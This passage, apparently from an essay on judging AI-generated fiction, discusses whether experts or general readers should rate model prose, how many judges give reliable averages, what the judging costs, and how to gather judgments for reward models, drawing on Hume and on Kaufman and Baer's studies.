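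Researchers could measure this by having readers choose between two excerpts, then giving them both complete books in random order. They would record which book each reader finished and which they rated higher. For models that people use repeatedly, researchers could give each reader ten stories from one model and ten from another over several weeks.

### Different prose for different readers

Hume expected good critics to disagree sometimes. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Some people love concise prose and others ornate prose. Hume called such preferences "innocent and unavoidable", and thought it was a mistake for a critic to approve of only one style.

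This suggests that readers could decide whether they want a plain thriller or a lyrical family novel, and people who know thrillers could judge whether the thriller is any good. Kaufman and Baer describe a similar division among film awards, where an award can be a good guide to one kind of success without being a good guide to the others. The Academy Awards may be the best guide to which films will influence later film-makers, the National Board of Review to what critics admire, and the People's Choice Awards to which films will make the most money.

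Serving several audiences is the most defensible of the three policies for a general-purpose writing model, because users want different things from each other and may want different things from day to day. A company with a narrower product can choose more easily. An editing tool for literary novelists should be trained mainly on the judgments of people who edit and write literary novels. A tool that explains medical letters to patients needs to satisfy patients, with doctors checking the facts.

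Serving several audiences also has problems. General readers agree so little about particular passages that they can hardly be treated as one audience. A model that guesses someone has little education and gives them only simple prose would also reinforce the divisions that Bourdieu described. Hume observed that many people who don't notice beauty on their own can enjoy it when someone points it out. It would be better to let people say what they want and sometimes offer them something different.

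### How many judges does a test need?

Whichever audience a developer chooses, the test needs enough judges to measure that audience's opinion reliably. Kaufman and colleagues reported that ten poets' average rating of the student poems had a reliability of 0.804, and ten students' average had a reliability of 0.575. If n judges have reliability R, the Spearman-Brown formula can be rearranged to give the number needed for a target reliability T:

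number needed = n × (T / (1 − T)) × ((1 − R) / R)

A target of 0.80 requires ten poets or thirty students. T / (1 − T) is 4 at that target, so the calculation is 10 × 4 × 0.196 / 0.804, or 9.8, for poets and 10 × 4 × 0.425 / 0.575, or 29.6, for students. A target of 0.90 would require 22 poets or 67 students.

The next table adds the stories from the companion study and a rough cost, based on the same assumed prices of $7.50 for an expert's judgment and $1.25 for a nonexpert's.

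| Judges | Reliability of ten judges | Number needed for 0.80 | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poets rating poems | 0.804 | 10 | $75 |
| Students rating poems | 0.575 | 30 | $38 |
| Writers rating stories | 0.924 | 4 | $30 |
| Students rating stories | 0.533 | 36 | $45 |

Hiring students is the cheaper way to get a reliable average for the poems, but hiring writers is cheaper for the stories, because the writers agreed so closely about them. A developer should therefore run a small pilot with each kind of text before deciding how many judges to hire. In a test set, where each text's score matters, having enough judges keeps the developer from mistaking noise for a difference in quality. A training set needs fewer judgments per text, because a reward model learns from thousands of texts.

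### Why thirty students can't replace ten poets

The thirty students' average would be as reliable as the ten poets', but it would measure what students think. In 2001 and 2002, NASA asked amateur astronomers to mark craters in photographs of Mars. Kaufman and Baer report that the averages of the amateurs' coordinates matched the experts' findings. Averaging worked because each crater has a real position and the amateurs' mistakes scatter around it. Students' ratings of poems scatter around the students' shared opinion, so averaging more of them gets closer to that opinion, not to the poets'.

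The table shows the expected correlation with the average of ten experts as a crowd grows. It uses the reported correlations and reliabilities for the student poems and stories.

| Who is compared with the ten experts | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 students | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 30 students | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 106 students | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| An unlimited number of students | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Another ten experts | 0.80 | 0.92 |

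For poems, hiring more than thirty students would barely help approximate the poets' opinion. For stories, a larger crowd gets much closer to the writers' opinion, but it still can't get as close as a second panel.

Kaufman and Baer allow novices to judge when researchers want to know what novices think, when earlier studies have shown that novices' ratings match experts' well enough, or when training has made them match. They suggest that the correlation of 0.71 between novices' and experts' ratings of stories might be high enough for comparing two large groups of stories.

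That is risky if experts and novices disagree about the feature that separates the two groups of stories. In this invented example, experts and students rate the same six stories, three plain and three lyrical.

| | Plain stories | Average | Lyrical stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |
| Students | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 3 |

Across the six stories, the experts' and students' scores correlate at 0.83, which is higher than 0.71, but the experts prefer the lyrical stories and the students prefer the plain ones. Researchers who relied on that correlation to replace the experts with students would be wrong about which style the experts prefer. The same error could occur in comparisons of human and AI prose, since experts and general readers leaned in opposite directions on the prompted models' passages.

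### Can training or partial expertise save money?

In a study that Kaufman and Baer describe, Dollinger and Shafran (2005) trained five people without artistic expertise by showing them drawings with experts' ratings. The trainees then rated 20 new drawings, and their scores correlated with five artists' scores at 0.87 for quality and 0.90 for overall creativity. Training on sample passages might work for prose too, but 20 drawings are too few to rely on. The training also may not have caused the agreement, because the trainees had graduate training in psychology and no untrained group rated the drawings for comparison.

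If training teaches readers to judge prose as experts do, their ratings will no longer show what ordinary readers like. A developer who wants to measure both expert and ordinary opinion therefore needs to keep some readers untrained.

Using quasi-experts, such as English teachers, in place of experts could also save money. Their ratings of short stories were close to those of published writers, but this may not hold for every kind of work. In a second experiment in their 2013 paper, Kaufman and colleagues had engineers (experts), first-year engineering students (quasi-experts) and psychology students (novices) rate mousetrap designs. The engineering students' ratings of creativity correlated at 0.96 with the psychology students' but at only 0.52 with the engineers'. There were just five mousetraps, so these correlations are very uncertain. Still, a developer should compare quasi-experts with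 experts on a sample of texts before substituting one for the other. Otherwise, the developer may pay more for quasi-experts whose ratings are no closer to the experts' than novices' ratings are.

### Collecting the judgments

Judges should not know who wrote a text, or that some of the texts come from AI, until they have finished. This prevents them from favouring well-known writers or marking down AI texts. Researchers should also randomise which text each judge sees first, since the piano competition shows that even an expert jury can favour performers because of when they play.

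An expert panel should include people with different training, such as magazine editors, translators, genre novelists and critics from several countries, as well as MFA graduates. Otherwise a developer could mistake the taste of one kind of programme for the standard of all experts. Each group needs enough members for its average rating to be reliable. Kaufman and Baer compared small groups of experts and found that writers' ratings correlated with psychologists' at 0.87 on poems but 0.67 on stories, while teachers' ratings correlated with psychologists' at 0.69 on poems but 0.90 on stories. The study had too few judges and texts to support a theory about that reversal.

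Experts and general readers should judge the same texts, and researchers should report each group's results separately. A single average can hide disagreement between the groups and create a false trend. If a company uses a larger share of experts in its latest test than in the one before, a model that experts rate lower than general readers do will get a lower overall score, even if the model hasn't changed. The company might then wrongly conclude that the model had become worse.

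The training data should record which group each judgment came from. A developer can then train a separate reward model for each group, or one reward model conditioned on the kind of reader. Either approach keeps a disagreement between groups from looking like indecision. Separate models are simpler, but expert judgments are expensive, and a small dataset may not be enough to train an expert model. A conditioned model could learn which faults all readers dislike from everyone's judgments, and use the expert judgments mainly to learn where experts differ from other readers.

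With two scores, a developer can also look for passages that both groups like, as both liked the fine-tuned model's, instead of assuming that pleasing one group must disappoint the other.

Some tests should use whole stories, long extracts and sets of many stories by the same model. Otherwise, training may reward an attractive opening to a dull book, or a pleasant story that the model writes again and again. These tests cost more per judgment, so a developer could use short passages for most of the training and the longer tests to check whether the short ones pick the right model.

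Costs also fall if experts judge only some of the texts. At the rates in the table of costs, thirty general readers for each of 1,000 texts would cost $37,500, and ten experts for each text would add $75,000. Having the experts judge a random 200 would add only $15,000. The sample must be random, because showing experts only the texts that divided the crowd would distort the estimate of how often the two groups disagree.
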